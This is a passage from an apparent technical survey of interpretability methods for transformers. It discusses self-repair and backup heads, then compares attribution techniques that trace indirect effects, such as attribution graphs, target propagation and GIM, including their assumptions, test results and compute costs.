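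Results from another task are also a reason not to assume that large models have little standing opposition. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, one later direction in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model opposed the verdict in the clean run by about 30 percent of the verdict's size. They chose this direction as an example, and the corresponding figure for Llama was only about 1 percent, so opposition varies widely even among models of similar size.

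Some of the measured trend may also come from the rules for choosing heads. Gupta and colleagues counted two copy-suppression heads in every model, however many heads it had. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, this rule would understate their standing suppression and count the rest as backup. That would change the explanation for the decline in total repair without changing the total itself.

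The choice of retrieval heads also affects the total. Half of a head's retrieval score comes from attending from the second "John" to the first, which happens before the last token. The ablations also remove the head's output at the second "John", and any resulting loss in later heads appears as a negative backup response. If the chosen heads attend more strongly between the two "John" tokens in larger models, repair will seem weaker in those models. Zero ablation may also skew the comparison, because zero may be further from a head's usual output in one model than in another. Repeating the comparison with mean or resample ablation, at the last token only, would show how much of the trend depends on these choices.

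## Attribution methods that include indirect paths

Direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects, and ablation needs a separate run for each component to measure them. Several methods instead start from the clean run, trace a component's output through later layers, and attribute to it what those layers write as a result. These methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed, and this determines which indirect effects they can capture.

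### Tracing logits back to the input tokens

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method called ALTI-Logit. The method first calculates how much each position contributes to a logit through each attention layer. Because each position's vector mixes information from several tokens, the method also estimates what share of the vector came from each input token. It assumes that each layer forms a position's new vector as a weighted average of the previous layer's vectors, and multiplies these weights through the layers to get each token's share.

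In the paper's illustration, the next word is "time", and two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to it. If "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, its credit is

10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6

This calculation treats a share of the whole vector as a share of its effect on the logit, although the two can differ widely. The method also traces only what the attention layers write and does not break down the MLP layers' contributions.

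Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which one word determines the right continuation, such as a singular subject that calls for "has" rather than "have". Their explanations ranked the deciding word higher than gradients or deleting words one at a time did. Tracing the mixing helped most when the deciding word was far from the verb. They did not check the results by intervening inside the model, so the test shows only that the explanations agree with grammar. A model might get the verb right for some other reason.

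### One step through a later attention head

CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, has thousands of neurons that direct attribution can't explain. Its image encoder is a transformer that splits an image into patches and produces its output at one extra position. The direct contributions of its MLP layers hardly vary from one image to the next. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore followed each neuron's output through one later attention head and from there straight to the model's output. They call this the second-order effect:

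second-order effect = Σ_h Σ_i (m_i × A_{h,i}) × (P W_h r)

Here m_i is the neuron's activation at position i, A_{h,i} is the attention that later head h pays to that position, and r is the neuron's output vector. W_h combines the head's value and output matrices, and P is the model's final projection. In a language model, we could replace P with an unembedding direction to get the neuron's contribution to a logit through one later head.

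They replaced these effects with averages for all neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model and measured how well the model still classified images. For comparison, they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the change affect the rest of the model. They call the result of this second intervention the indirect effect, but this report defines it as the total effect.

| Replaced with averages | Accuracy afterward | Variance explained by one direction |
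|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Neuron activations | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The model did much better when its later layers could respond, which Gandelsman and colleagues attribute to self-repair. Erasure could explain some of the difference without any backup, because the first intervention leaves in place any later MLP output that cancels these neurons' contributions.

In a separate experiment that avoided ablation, the researchers used second-order effects to find concepts that a neuron links to the wrong class, then used those concepts to generate misleading images. On average, CLIP mistook 22.7 out of 100 images of dogs for deer, compared with 6.3 when the researchers chose the concepts from the neurons' total effects. Second-order effects also produced more errors for the other four pairs of classes tested. This suggests that the second-order calculation identified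 real influences on the output, even though it ignores how neurons affect later heads' queries and keys.

### Adding up paths of any length

Attribution graphs extend the calculation to longer paths. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a model's MLP layers using learned features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

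To study a prompt, they substitute these features for the MLP layers and add back whatever the features fail to rebuild as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization scales at their clean values. The substitute model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is the edge

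E(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ (d_{s,ℓ} · J_ℓ e_t)

where a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ covers every route from layer ℓ to the target through residual connections and attention heads. A residual step leaves the vector unchanged, and a head multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and by the head's value and output matrices.

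For an edge to a logit, an unembedding direction replaces e_t. The edge includes paths through attention heads, so a feature at an earlier position can have a "direct" edge to the logit even though its direct effect, as defined here, is zero.

A feature can also act through other features. To measure its influence over all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to one. If N is the matrix of these rescaled edges, N² covers paths with two steps, N³ covers paths with three, and so on. The sum over all paths is

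B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose feature X supplies 20 percent of a logit's input directly. It also supplies 60 percent of the input to feature Y, which in turn supplies 50 percent of the logit's input. Then X has an influence of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

This number has no sign. If Y lowers the logit, X's influence is still 0.5, although the signed paths would sum to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The influence score can identify important features, but correcting an attribution for erasure requires the original signed edges.

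The researchers ran several checks on an 18-layer language model:

- They ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the predictions changed. Influence over all paths predicted the size of the change better than the edges to the logit alone did.
- For pairs of features, they compared the influence of the earlier one with the effect of ablating it on the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72.
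- They made the same small changes in the substitute model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the changes.

The last result is a reason to trust short paths more than long ones. All of these comparisons also held the original model's attention patterns fixed, so they don't measure how well a graph predicts the effect of an ordinary ablation, in which later heads' attention patterns can change. The graphs also normally show only features that are active in the clean run, so they leave out any backup features that are inactive in that run.

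### Explaining where heads attend

Freezing the attention patterns can remove the most interesting part of the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why any head attended to that word. Freezing would also hide the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small and head L24 H18 in Chinchilla, which mainly direct other heads' attention.

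Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. A head's query and key each depend linearly on a normalized residual vector. If we write both vectors as sums of features, the attention score before the softmax becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i f′_j (v_i · W_QK v′_j) + terms for biases and errors

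Here f_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the position that attends, f′_j and v′_j are those of a feature at the position it attends to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. They also calculate how much of each graph edge passes through each head, to find which heads' scores need explaining.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. The researchers selected between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads and suppressed the feature for such names in those heads' keys. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for an aunt. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. They suspect that, when not frozen, the other heads had compensated by attending to "Sally" when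 the selected heads stopped. A graph with frozen attention can't include this compensation.

They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the color fit, and others when it didn't. Putting "red" in place of "yellow" in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Their version of the graph also uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so its edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

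### Carrying the target backward

Attribution graphs require training a second network for each model. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid this by working backward from the answer. They start with the token's unembedding direction, t, and update it at each layer to include the ways in which that layer could turn an earlier vector into support for the token:

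t_mid = t_after + g_MLP(t_after)

t_before = t_mid + g_attention(t_mid)

A component's score is the dot product of its output with t at the point where it writes. The two g terms supply the indirect part of the score. Without them, t would stay the same throughout the model and the score would be the component's direct attribution, apart from the normalization.

Both terms are approximations based on values from the clean run. The MLP term gives equal weight to the two numbers that each neuron multiplies together. The attention term gives half its weight to the information a head copies and a quarter each to the head's queries and keys. Unlike an attribution graph with frozen attention, this method can credit a head that directs another head's attention. The weights are a compromise, because when Jantsch and colleagues varied them, credit was most accurate for input tokens with 50 to 70 percent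 of the weight on copied information, and for components with about 20 percent.

The scores were compared with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 prompts from the indirect object task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed.

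The last figure is less useful than it looks because we need the patching results to know which heads belong in that group. We would also need the same comparison for direct attribution to know how much the indirect paths improved the scores.

Another test removed or restored the top-ranked components and combined the results into one score. On factual prompts, target propagation scored 123.5, and ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.8. On the indirect object task, the activation ranking did slightly better, with 92.9 against 86.9 for target propagation.

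Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that attributing a single logit misses mechanisms that work by suppression. Their example is the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, but those heads lower the correct name's logit, so a single-logit score should show them as negative. The problem is more serious for heads that help by lowering a competitor's logit, as head 10.7 does when it suppresses "love" so that the model predicts "war". Since the backward rules are linear in t, starting from the difference between two unembedding directions would include suppression of one chosen competitor.

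### When several positions carry the same information

Some indirect effects are hard to find even with exact gradients or ablations. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we ablate the first position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position and the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If we ablate both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

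The gradient has the same problem. If A_j is the attention weight on position j and g_j is the rate at which the logit changes with that weight, then the rate at which the logit changes with the score is

A_j × Σ_k A_k (g_j − g_k)

For the first position, the comparison with the second gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the comparison with the third has a weight of zero. The gradient is therefore zero, although the first two positions together supply the whole output. Direct logit attribution would credit each of them with half of the head's contribution. But both ablation and gradients would make an earlier component that helps the head find one of these positions look unimportant.

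Edin and colleagues compare this to two soldiers who shoot the same prisoner. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them separately would make both seem innocent.

The correction leaves the forward run unchanged but recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 when calculating the gradient, which makes the weights more even. For instance, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. In the gradient for the first position, only the comparison with the third position is nonzero. It is multiplied by the product of their two weights, which rises from 0.005 to 0.031, so the gradient is no longer close to zero.

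They found this redundancy in every text they tested, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per text, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate ablations, and the corrected gradient was closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient. They selected cases in which the positions made similar contributions, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much the mechanism hides in general.

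The complete method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also freezes the normalization and, to prevent double counting, halves gradients where two quantities are multiplied. For example, if x = 3, the product of 4x and 5x is 180, but multiplying the product's gradient by x gives 360, because x contributes to the gradient through both factors.

On a benchmark that scores how well the selected parts of a model perform a task by themselves, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task and 0.27 for random selection. Information Flow Routes, a later method by ALTI-Logit's first author, averaged 0.40. On the benchmark's other measure, which doesn't depend on whether a contribution is positive or negative, GIM only matched the best earlier method.

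The softmax correction probably accounts for a small part of GIM's advantage. In tests on input tokens, removing it usually did less harm than removing either of the other two changes, and sometimes improved the results. The correction assumes that redundant scores change together. If an intervention would change only one of them, the small ordinary gradient is correct.

### Cost and coverage

| Method | Held fixed | What it adds to direct attribution | Cost |
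|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Attention patterns and estimated mixing shares | Tokens' influence through earlier layers | Calculation from a clean run |
| Second-order effects | Attention patterns and normalization | Paths through one later head | Calculation from clean runs |
| Attribution graphs | Attention patterns, normalization and error terms | Longer paths through heads and active features | Training a transcoder, then one backward pass per target |
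| Feature pairs in attention scores | Clean-run feature activations and normalization | Reasons why heads attend where they do | Training autoencoders for every layer |
| Target propagation | Approximate responses from the clean run | Paths through MLPs, values, queries and keys | One forward and one backward pass |
| GIM | Normalization | Redundant attention scores, along with other indirect paths | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

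Training a transcoder can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-center GPU, for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 3,844 hours for a nine-billion-parameter model. Once trained, the transcoder can be used to study any number of prompts. Target propagation needs no training, and its speed advantage over activation patching is largest on long texts. On a reading comprehension dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, target propagation took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

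Methods that keep the sign of each path's contribution can account for erasure, because the canceling write is already present in the clean run. Backup is harder to detect. A gradient that includes the connection between a primary head and its backup can detect the backup from the clean run if the backup's contribution grows steadily as the primary's output shrinks, but not if the backup responds only once most of that output is gone.
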